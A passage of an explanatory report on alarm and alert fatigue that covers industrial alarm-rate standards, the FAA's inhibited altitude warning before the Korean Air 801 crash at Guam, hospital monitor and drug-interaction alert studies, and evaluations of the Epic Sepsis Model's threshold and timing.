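| Less than one every ten minutes | under 6 | very likely to be acceptable |

The survey average of five alarms in ten minutes is 30 an hour, which puts the typical control room in the over-demanding row on an ordinary day. Under the guideline, up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset is manageable, and more than 100 is definitely excessive. If the operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 per ten minutes at the end.

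Two formal standards followed, ISA-18.2 in the United States in 2009 and the international IEC 62682 in 2014. Both keep about six alarms an hour as the acceptable rate and 12 as the most an operator can manage. They also count alarm floods separately, typically defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and recommend that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

The separate count matters because averages hide floods. In *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well*, ABB, which sells control systems, proposes dividing a month's alarms by the operator hours worked, and treats much more than six an hour as too many. Suppose one operator position normally receives three alarms an hour, which is 2,160 in a 30-day month. Adding all 275 alarms from the flood before the Milford Haven explosion raises the average only to 3.4, so the plant would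 still pass ABB's test comfortably that month.

These figures are based on what a person can do in ten minutes and don't take the accuracy of the sensors into account. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, another supplier of control systems, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the documents. The targets do not come from controlled experiments. Emerson calls them a reasonable starting point and advises a plant to survey its operators and study its own disturbances before setting a target. An alarm that needs one valve closed takes less time than one that needs a diagnosis, so a single number can't suit every control room.

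A limit on the number of alarms also changes the threshold calculation. The formula in the first section gives every false alarm the same weight, however many others arrive that hour. Suppose the 1,000 cases in that section's worked example reach a single operator over one day. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the formula puts the best threshold at 0.6, which produces about 273 alarms a day, or 11 an hour. That is already close to the maximum for one person, without counting alarms from other devices. The designer would have to raise the threshold to about 1.1 to stay under six an hour, and accept roughly two more missed events out of 20. A designer of AI advice could set a limit on volume in the same way.

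### Deciding whether an alarm should exist

Plant engineers can cut the number of alarms by raising thresholds, but they usually begin by asking whether each alarm should exist, a step they call alarm rationalisation. The international standards place it early in the alarm management lifecycle, after a plant has written its general policy and listed its possible alarms, and before engineers design and install them.

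A team that includes operators goes through the list one alarm at a time. Typical questions, according to Human Factors 101, are whether the plant needs the alarm, what the person has to do when it sounds, what happens if nobody responds, and how much time there is to respond. HSE's principle is that every alarm must have a defined response. If the team can't name one, the signal should not interrupt anybody, though it may still be worth logging or showing on a screen. For example, a pump stopping needs no alarm when the operator has just stopped it. If three sensors report the same blocked pipe, one alarm may be enough.

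The answers about consequences and time determine an alarm's priority. The usual advice is to give about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high priority is reserved for a few alarms. At Milford Haven these proportions were nearly reversed, with most alarms given high priority.

HSE also wants alarm levels that leave the operator enough time to finish the response before the situation gets worse. Suppose a tank fills by 1% a minute and an operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause and divert the flow. The alarm must then sound at 85% or lower. If the level often reaches 85% in normal running, the team has to choose between nuisance alarms and too little time to respond, unless it changes the plant, for example with a bigger tank or an automatic cut-off.

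Progress on alarm management was slow at first. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* reports that in an informal survey of 20 refining and petrochemical companies in 2001, seven years after the explosion, 30% said they were doing quite a bit about it, half were just starting, and the rest were doing little or nothing.

One weakness of rationalisation is that the team has to foresee every situation in which an alarm could be useful, and an alarm that has only ever been a nuisance is the easiest to remove.

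### The warning that Guam's controllers did not get

Korean Air flight 801 left Seoul for Guam on the evening of 5 August 1997 and reached the island after midnight, in rain. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle was out of service for reconstruction, so the crew had to descend in steps, checking their distance from a radio beacon. The captain was tired, and the crew were unsure whether the beam was working. The aircraft descended too early and hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles short of the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

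*Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), deals in large part with the minimum safe altitude warning system, which runs on air traffic controllers' radar computers. The system compares each aircraft's reported altitude with a stored terrain map, and alerts the controller by sight and sound when the aircraft drops below a safe altitude or is about to. The pilots don't get the warning unless the controller passes it on.

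The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In March 1993 its technicians developed software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left protection only in a ring one nautical mile wide, far out over the ocean, which was less than 4% of the original area. The FAA told investigators that this was a temporary measure to reduce false or "nuisance" warnings. When the Board asked for documents giving the reasons, the FAA could not explain specifically why it had made the change.

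The new software went into operation in February 1995. That July, FAA evaluators noted the blocked warning as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up because the agency had no established policy on the system. An updated version in April 1996 contained the same block. Evaluators returned in April 1997 and did not mention it. The block, meant to be temporary, had been in force for two and a half years when flight 801 arrived.

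After the crash, the FAA simulated the flight with the block removed. An alert would have sounded on the approach controller's display at 1:41:22 a.m., as the aircraft passed through 1,700 feet, about 64 seconds before it hit the hill.

It is uncertain whether 64 seconds would have been enough. The approach controller, who was working three positions alone while a colleague took a break, had already told the crew to switch to the airport tower's frequency. He was still responsible for watching the flight on radar but could no longer speak to the crew directly. He would have had to call the tower, and its controller would have had to radio the crew in time for them to climb. At 1:41:22 he was also on a sixteen-second call with a control centre in California. That call ended 56 seconds before the crash, and the tower had no other aircraft to handle, so a warning could have reached the cockpit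 in time.

The inhibited warning might not have saved the aircraft. The controller was not watching the flight, which the Board judged substandard. A cruder, silent warning system on his other radar display produced an alert six seconds before the crash, and he did not notice it. The captain also failed to react to alerts from an onboard device that sensed the approaching ground. An audible alarm might have got the controller's attention, but the simulation could test only the software, not how he would have responded.

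The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the failure of the first officer and flight engineer to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The Board also found that the FAA contributed to the accident through its "intentional inhibition" of the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's own account of the crash, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" in its version of that finding.

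### The price of the nuisance alarms

The FAA restored the warning at Guam 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the software to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or less than one an hour. That is well below the six an hour that is acceptable under EEMUA 191, but controllers also have other alerts to answer and far less time for each than refinery operators.

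At that rate, inhibiting the warning for two and a half years spared the controllers about 16,000 nuisance alarms. Checking them at half a minute each would have taken about 135 hours. The crash killed 228 people, so the controllers were spared about 70 nuisance alarms for each death. Even if the warning had only a one-in-four chance of saving the aircraft, they were spared fewer than 300 for each life it could be expected to save. By the cost formula, inhibiting the warning was far from justified.

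The calculation favors the warning in some respects. Nobody recorded how many nuisance alarms the original settings produced, and the number may have been far above 18 a day. The calculation also starts from a crash that happened, whereas the FAA had to decide in 1993 without knowing that there would be one. Finally, it assumes that a controller would still respond to the one true alarm after 16,000 false ones. Controllers in Wickens and colleagues' study kept responding to conflict alerts, but about half of those alerts were true, whereas almost none would have been at Guam.

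A single crash can't establish how controllers would have responded to the warning, but it does show how long a warning can stay inhibited when nobody is responsible for restoring it.

### Where one remedy risks the other

The obvious remedy for Milford Haven is to remove alarms, but the FAA had inhibited a warning at Guam. The difference lies largely in how the decision is made. A rationalisation team would have found that the altitude warning has a clear response, telling the pilot to climb, and that ignoring a true warning could kill hundreds of people. Under HSE's principles, such an alarm stays and engineers work on its false alarms. The FAA was able to do this within 17 days once the work became urgent. ISA-18.2 also provides for authorisation, a record and regular review when staff suppress an alarm or take it out of service, so that temporary measures are reconsidered.

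A written rule is not enough, however. FAA rules already allowed staff to inhibit the altitude warning only temporarily and asked them to send a short report when they did. The agency had also been warned of the danger in 1989, when a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck four power cables inside a zone where the FAA had blocked altitude alerts to reduce false ones. The Board asked the FAA to keep such zones as small as possible. The agency changed its written guidance, and the Board closed the matter as satisfactory on 28 January 1994. That same month, the FAA's technical centre delivered to Guam the software that blocked the warning in all but the outermost mile.

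Milder ways of suppressing false alarms can also leave controllers unwarned. At Dulles airport, near Washington, the system stayed silent until radar had recorded an aircraft below the limit twice, or had predicted it there three times, so that a single faulty reading would not raise an alarm. In June 1994 a Learjet crashed short of the runway there after only one radar return below the limit, killing all 12 people on board. At a smaller airport in Georgia, the tower's display showed altitude alerts without sound, which spares a busy controller the interruption. In January 1995 that tower received four alerts about one light aircraft, but the controller was occupied with other duties and did not see them before the aircraft crashed, killing the pilot.

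Trying to prevent another accident like Guam can lead to too many alarms, as at Milford Haven. After an accident it is easy to argue for one more alarm, a lower threshold or a louder sound, and each change may be sensible on its own. In a computerised control room an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit, and nobody notices the added burden until a storm sets off hundreds at once. After the Georgia crash the Board asked the FAA to add sound to the altitude alerts in such towers. The FAA's own rules told tower controllers to spend most of their time looking out at the runways, so every false alert that sounds there distracts them from that.

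In a few places, the terrain may make the warning unusable at any setting. When the FAA checked its systems after the Guam crash, it reported that it had left the altitude warning off at Aspen, in the Colorado mountains, because of the many false alerts there. It had told pilots that the warning was off. Investigators looked for a similar notice to pilots about Guam and could not find one.

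## Hospital monitors and drug-order warnings

Hospital staff get automatic warnings mainly from bedside monitors and ordering software. The monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing or oxygen level passes a limit, or when they detect an abnormal heart rhythm. The ordering software, which doctors use to order drugs and tests, shows a message when a prescription looks risky, for example because two drugs interact. Hospitals can change the thresholds of both. Researchers who studied such changes usually counted the warnings before and after, but much less often counted the patients who came to harm.

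### A month of alarms in intensive care

In 2010 a patient at a prominent American hospital died after a cardiac arrest, although the bedside monitor had sounded several times for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the case and presents a study that recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013.

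The 461 patients set off about 2.56 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear about 16 an hour from them alone, more than the 12 considered manageable for a plant operator under EEMUA 191.

Four nurse scientists used the full heart trace, blood pressure and medical records to judge whether alarms for six types of heart rhythm were true. When two of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

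| Alarm | What the monitor reports | Alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | no heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | slower run of such beats | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 88% |
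| Ventricular bradycardia | very slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. Nobody can calculate the actual false positive rate here, because that would require counting all the moments when nothing was wrong.

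A single patient produced 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

That patient's heart signal was weak in most of the leads, the different electrical views of the heart that the electrodes provide. The software missed heartbeats and falsely reported pauses and stopped hearts, although one lead had a signal strong enough to count the beats. Pacemakers caused other false alarms. The monitors have a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them. Movement also caused false alarms, since the electrical noise from brushing teeth can look like a lethal rhythm. Software that used all seven leads would better distinguish real events from false ones, so a hospital could cut false alarms without missing more real events.

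It would also make alarms easier to check. The bedside screen showed only two leads, and in some false alarms for ventricular fibrillation the one clean lead was not on it. A nurse looking at the screen would have seen what appeared to be a dying patient, though a look at the bed might have shown the patient brushing their teeth.

Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. Of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true, but 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

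Drew and colleagues rated only the alarms that sounded, so they could not tell how many emergencies the monitors missed. Their figures show that a nurse can infer little from hearing an alarm, but a designer would also need the hit rate, the share of emergencies that set off an alarm, to judge whether the thresholds were too low.

### How long nurses take to respond

A PPV of 11% is close to that of the worst alarm in the simulated chemical plant, where students ignored most red lights. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, a 2015 paper by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, is based on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at an American children's hospital. An alarm counted as actionable only if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of patient alarms in intensive care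 and 99% on the ordinary ward were not actionable.

Bonafide and colleagues timed nurses' responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Both the cry-wolf effect and alert fatigue predict this pattern. But patients with many alarms may also have had busier nurses, and the team asked for further research that took workload into account.

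They did this research themselves in a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), which followed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical ward over 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated a typical response time of about ten minutes and found no link between it and the number of non-actionable alarms the nurse had received in the previous two hours.

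Other factors did predict response time. Nurses reached an alarm for a lethal rhythm in just over a minute. They responded about twice as fast to a child who had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and more slowly when a family member was at the bedside. Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift.

Most of these differences are sensible. A parent in the room can call for help, and a child who has needed treatment once is more likely to need it again. The nurses seem to have been estimating the chance that each alarm mattered, much as the air traffic controllers did. But the slowing over the shift is unrelated to the patient and suggests ordinary tiredness. The study can't show that the nurses estimated well. With 50 actionable alarms among thousands, a serious delay would be so rare that 551 hours of filming could miss it.

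### Fewer alarms and the missed emergencies

A hospital can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, delaying them a few seconds, or silencing a whole class of alarm. Drew and colleagues' month of recordings contains an example for each change, though they tested none of them.

One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute because of a known, persistent rhythm disorder. The hospital's standard upper limit was 130, so the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate in six days, and another 15,296 for the rhythm disorder. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 for this patient, which would probably have removed most of the heart-rate alarms, but a real rise from 133 to 148 would then not have triggered one.

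A delay suits alarms for conditions that matter only if they last. In the cardiac unit, 6,196 alarms reported a shift in part of the heart trace that can indicate the heart muscle is getting too little blood. The usual criterion requires the shift to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms ended sooner. Waiting one minute would have reduced the unit's alarms of this kind from 200 a day to about 17 without losing any that met the criterion. A 30-second wait for ventricular tachycardia would also have caught all 12 sustained episodes, but help for those patients would have started half a minute later, which matters in a cardiac arrest.

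The alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which sounded 4,361 times, is the clearest case for silencing a class of alarms. Guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm, and none of these alarms preceded a resuscitation call. The manufacturer had set the alarm to appear as a silent message, but the hospital had chosen to give it a sound.

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014), by Whalen and colleagues, describes several such changes on a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center. The team widened the heart-rate limits and removed a class of warning tones that stopped by themselves, leaving only alarms that a nurse had to answer. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the team reported no harm from missed events.

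A pilot on one unit can't establish that widening alarm limits is safe, because the emergencies that matter are so rare. In Drew and colleagues' month of recordings from 77 beds, six patients had sustained ventricular tachycardia. If that hospital had widened its limits and the monitors had still caught all six, the true chance of missing such a patient could still have been as high as 39%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. To bring that upper bound below 5%, the hospital would have to catch about 59 such patients in a row, which would take about ten months at six a month.

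Removing alarms may still be the better choice when staff would otherwise remove them on their own, because a hospital that sets its limits deliberately at least knows what it has given up. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier experience had worn the nurses out, which is similar to what the FAA did at Guam.

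### Overload or habit

Unlike monitor alarms, drug and care reminders come from software that logs each one along with the doctor's response, so researchers can study them in very large numbers. Ancker and colleagues used such records to test two explanations of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too much information and have too little time to pick out what matters, so the remedy would be fewer alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar, so the remedy would be to retire old alerts or change how they look.

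If overload contributes to alert fatigue, acceptance should be lower among clinicians with more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. If desensitisation contributes, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and less often later. The records covered 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug warnings between 2010 and mid-2013.

Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when each visit brought more of them and when more were repeats, with the reductions of 30% per extra reminder and 10% per five percentage points of repeats mentioned earlier. The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference. A clinician in this group typically got about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20%. By the 30% figure, a fourth reminder would lower acceptance to 14% and a fifth to about 10%. The total acted on per visit would also fall slightly,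 from 0.60 with three reminders to 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five. These estimates assume that the differences between clinicians come from the reminders themselves.

The evidence for desensitisation was weak. Only six new reminders ran long enough for Ancker and colleagues to follow month by month, and just one, for flu vaccine, showed an early peak and then a decline. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

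This does not rule out desensitisation. The clinicians already worked with more than 90 kinds of reminder, so someone tired of pop-up boxes may have dismissed a new one from the first day, and the monthly figures would show no fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The response to those alerts was strong at the start, so it had room to decline.

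When clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. That could be habit, but it could equally be a considered decision about a patient who has refused the vaccine.

### Showing only the severe warnings

Drug-interaction software grades each warning by severity, so a hospital can choose to show only warnings at or above a certain grade. In January 2014, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

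The share of drug orders that set off any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see how doctors responded to each type of warning, the researchers looked at orders that set off exactly one. Among these, interaction warnings dropped from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that prescribers accepted by cancelling the order rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

The near-doubling may not reflect any change in behaviour. The records before the change did not distinguish intermediate warnings from severe ones. If prescribers had accepted 3.9% of severe warnings all along, and about as many severe warnings had appeared before the change as after, they would have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate ones. Removing the intermediate warnings would then have raised the average to 3.9% without anyone paying more attention. The paper acknowledges that a comparison of severe warnings alone might have shown no difference.

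Warnings about other risks are a better test of alert fatigue, because the hospital did not change them. If prescribers had been ignoring these warnings out of fatigue, they should have accepted more of them once there were fewer interaction warnings. The hospital had hoped for an improvement, but the acceptance rate stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-prescription warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings.

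With the higher threshold, prescribers also cancelled fewer orders in response to single interaction warnings, 175 compared with 398 in the first period. Some of the 223 lost cancellations may have been needless, but others may have prevented harm. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so it could not have detected harm from the missing warnings.

A hospital can present the milder warnings differently instead of removing them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals. One sorted its interaction warnings into tiers by severity, and the other showed them all alike. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other. A conference slide that appears to use the same data, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, gives 29% and 11% for the middle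 tier.

The 100% acceptance of the most severe warnings at the tiered hospital is less impressive than it looks, because those warnings were hard stops, meaning the software would not let the order through. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites the figure in support of tiering and describes clinicians as accepting these warnings every time, but they had no other option. A hard stop forces compliance whether the warning is right or wrong, so it is reasonable only for drug combinations that are practically never justified.

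The middle tier is better evidence, since doctors at both hospitals could dismiss those warnings. The slide attributes the higher acceptance to less alert fatigue, because the tiered hospital interrupted doctors less often. That is plausible, but the tiers may also have helped by showing doctors which warnings deserved attention, as graded alarms are meant to. Other differences between the two hospitals may also have affected acceptance. Like the Baltimore researchers, Paterno and colleagues measured how doctors responded to the warnings, not whether fewer patients had drug reactions.

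### Why doctors override correct and incorrect warnings

Researchers often treat a high override rate, the share of warnings that doctors dismiss, as a sign of alert fatigue. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings classed as very severe. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a rate of 92.2% at a Saudi hospital.

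A doctor who read every warning carefully might override nearly as many as one who read none. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that only one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already managing the risk or it didn't apply. If the same were true in a hospital, a perfectly attentive doctor would override 91% of warnings, and one who clicked through without reading would override 100%. An override rate between those figures could come from either kind of doctor or a mixture.

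A doctor can override a warning and still follow its advice, because the software records an override whenever the doctor goes ahead with the prescription. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%). If these reasons are accurate, about 60% of the overrides complied with the warning. They may not be, because a busy doctor can pick a reason from the list just to close the box.

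Most of the overrides at the teaching hospital were probably correct. Pharmacists reviewed some of them and recommended a change in only 3.2%. One pair of blood thinners accounted for half of all the warnings. The software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period before and after each order, and it ignored test results that would have shown some patients to be safe. But if the reviewed cases were typical, pharmacists would have questioned about 1,100 of the overridden prescriptions over three years. Prescribers accepted about four in five of the pharmacists' recommendations, even though they had overridden the software's warnings on the same prescriptions.

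To detect alert fatigue in its records, a hospital would need to know how many overrides were wrong and whether wrong overrides became more common as clinicians received more warnings, but hardly any hospitals collect this information.

### Measuring fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for the criteria researchers use to decide whether alert fatigue is present. They examined 22 systematic reviews of warnings sent to clinicians. Only one defined alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. The most common measures were the number of alerts (12 reviews), the override rate (10) and the acceptance rate (10). Three reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

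Researchers who measure fatigue by the number of alerts assume that more alerts cause clinicians to respond less, which is what they want to find out. Research on monitors has the same gap. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, people generally accept that a heavier alarm load increases fatigue, but there is no agreed way to measure the fatigue and no good evidence of how strong the link is.

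Ray and colleagues also point out that fatigue should affect all kinds of alerts. Someone who has stopped reading alerts will override every kind at similar rates, so wrong overrides will be most common for the most relevant kind. If override rates differ a lot between kinds, clinicians are still telling them apart, and the problem may be how one kind of warning presents its risk. Showing that kind less often would not help and could hide real dangers.

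One proposed measure of alert fatigue is a statistically significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. Overriding a warning can be an appropriate response, so a doctor who correctly dismisses 91% of warnings would not count as fatigued. The fall must also last, so a bad week in flu season would not count.

Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and doing so would be laborious because experts would have to judge each response against the patient's record. A test would also need a baseline, because most hospitals have had their alarms for years, and staff who were already ignoring them when measurement began would show no further decline. Ancker and colleagues came close to this design with six new reminders, but they recorded whether clinicians accepted a reminder, not whether they should have.

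Click records can't show why a response to an alert failed. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* uses interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals to identify failures at four stages.

A doctor may not notice the alert. This happened mostly with passive alerts, such as icons that do not interrupt, but also with some pop-up boxes. One doctor called them "part of the furniture". A doctor who does notice an alert may recognise it by its title, colour or layout and close it without reading the rest. Several doctors considered this efficient and not tiring, but it becomes risky when an allergy warning looks like a drug-interaction warning, as some did.

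At the next stage, the doctor reads the alert but judges it from memory. The doctor read it properly the first time, decided it was not relevant, and now applies that decision to later patients without checking which drugs the alert names. Finally, the response can become automatic, so that the doctor closes the alert before thinking about it. A few doctors said that making a mistake had broken the habit for a while, but it returned.

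Some doctors said they did read the alerts but found it exhausting to work out what they meant. They spent a long time on them and felt frustrated, and some later began to dismiss such alerts quickly. A researcher using the hospital's records would interpret their early careful reading as good engagement or as slowness, depending on what the researcher expected.

The right remedy depends on the stage at which an alert fails. Making an icon larger may help a doctor who does not notice it, but not one who recognises the alert and assumes it is irrelevant. That doctor needs software that does not show the alert when the patient has taken both drugs safely for months. Asking for a reason makes some doctors at least skim the text. Leaving out the "not now" button, which postpones an alert, signals that the hospital considers the alert important, since one doctor inferred that nothing with that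 button could be essential.

The doctors rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They complained about irrelevant and repeated alerts and about several arriving at once, which agrees with Ancker and colleagues' results on repeats and alerts per visit. But many also described becoming desensitised over time, which Ancker and colleagues did not find. Both findings could be right if doctors get used to alerts in general during their first months of practice, before any particular new reminder appears.

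The interviews also suggest that fatigue varies with the situation. The same doctor might read alerts on a quiet afternoon but click past them on a ward round or late at night. Doctors also learned from colleagues, and juniors who watched seniors dismiss alerts with a sigh took this to be normal. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because each member assumed someone else would deal with them.

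As far as the researchers knew, none of these doctors had used AI-based alerts. The researchers expect that such alerts could be more relevant, but that doctors in a hurry may then accept them as automatically as they now dismiss other alerts. This would count as a success if the alerts were judged by how often doctors accept them.

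## The Epic Sepsis Model and its alert threshold

The drug warnings in the previous section follow fixed rules. Other hospital alerts use a statistical model to score every patient, and the hospital chooses the score at which the alert fires. One of the most widely used is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

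Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its common signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other conditions, so doctors can miss it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, put the number of American adults in hospital with sepsis at 1.7 million a year, and cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An alert could save lives if it came before staff noticed the sepsis themselves.

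Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The software takes test results, medication and other items from the patient's record, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended alerting at a score between 5 and 8 and let each hospital choose. An operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

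### A score of 6 at Michigan

Researchers at the university checked that threshold against 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The following table includes only scores from before its onset.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

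The alert had a hit rate of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a PPV of 12%. The absence of an alert gave almost no reassurance, because a patient whose score stayed below 6 had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for a patient picked at random. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, which corresponds to a separation (d′) of about half a standard deviation. The separation in the first section's worked example was four times as large.

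At a PPV of 12%, staff would examine about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis. The journal first printed 15 instead of eight, then corrected the figure in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so staff would have had to answer 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up. At ten minutes an alert, that is a little over six hours of work, which might be worthwhile for one such patient. The number of alerts was not overwhelming either. Counting each stay once, there were about 22 a day across the whole hospital, while a single intensive-care bed in Drew and colleagues' study produced 187 audible alarms a day.

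The model keeps producing scores, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours, so the workload grows quickly if staff respond more than once to the same patient. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who re-examined patients every time the score passed 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. Silencing repeat alerts would remove most of that work, but seven out of eight alerts would still be false.

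### Alerts that follow the doctor

A correct alert is of little use if it comes after treatment has begun. Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They evaluated the model three times at the threshold of 6, using each patient's scores up to a progressively earlier point.

| Scores counted | Area under the ROC curve | Hit rate | PPV |
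|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the area under the curve is slightly lower than guessing would give, and the PPV is what a hospital would get by alerting staff about randomly chosen patients.

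A likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, which raises the score and can trigger an alert for a condition the doctor already suspects. Staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected) for 85% of the sepsis patients before those patients met the formal criteria.

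Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less to score early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its area also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The area for Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so missing data can't account for all of the drop. The last row may somewhat understate the performance of Epic's model, because doctors also order lactate tests for patients in whom they don't suspect sepsis.

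The time window matters just as much in a busy emergency department. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023, again with version 1 and a threshold of 6. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and the researchers counted its successes in two ways.

| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time during the hospital stay |
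|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| False alerts | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| Hit rate | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |

Both columns describe the same alerts. The 1,703 that change from false to true were for patients whose sepsis began before the alert or more than six hours after it. The six-hour column slightly overstates the hit rate because it leaves these patients out of the sepsis cases. With them included, the hit rate is 10%.

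Half of the 2,253 alerts came after the onset of sepsis, so the median lead time was 0 minutes. The hospital's settings may have caused some of the delay, because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, and a score could pass 6 before then.

Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, and emphasize that its specificity and negative predictive value were similar to those of Epic's model. But any alert that seldom fires for a rare condition does well on both measures. The random alert had a positive predictive value of 0.41% within six hours, against 7.6% for Epic's, so Epic's score did carry information, though much of it came too late.

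### Epic's defence

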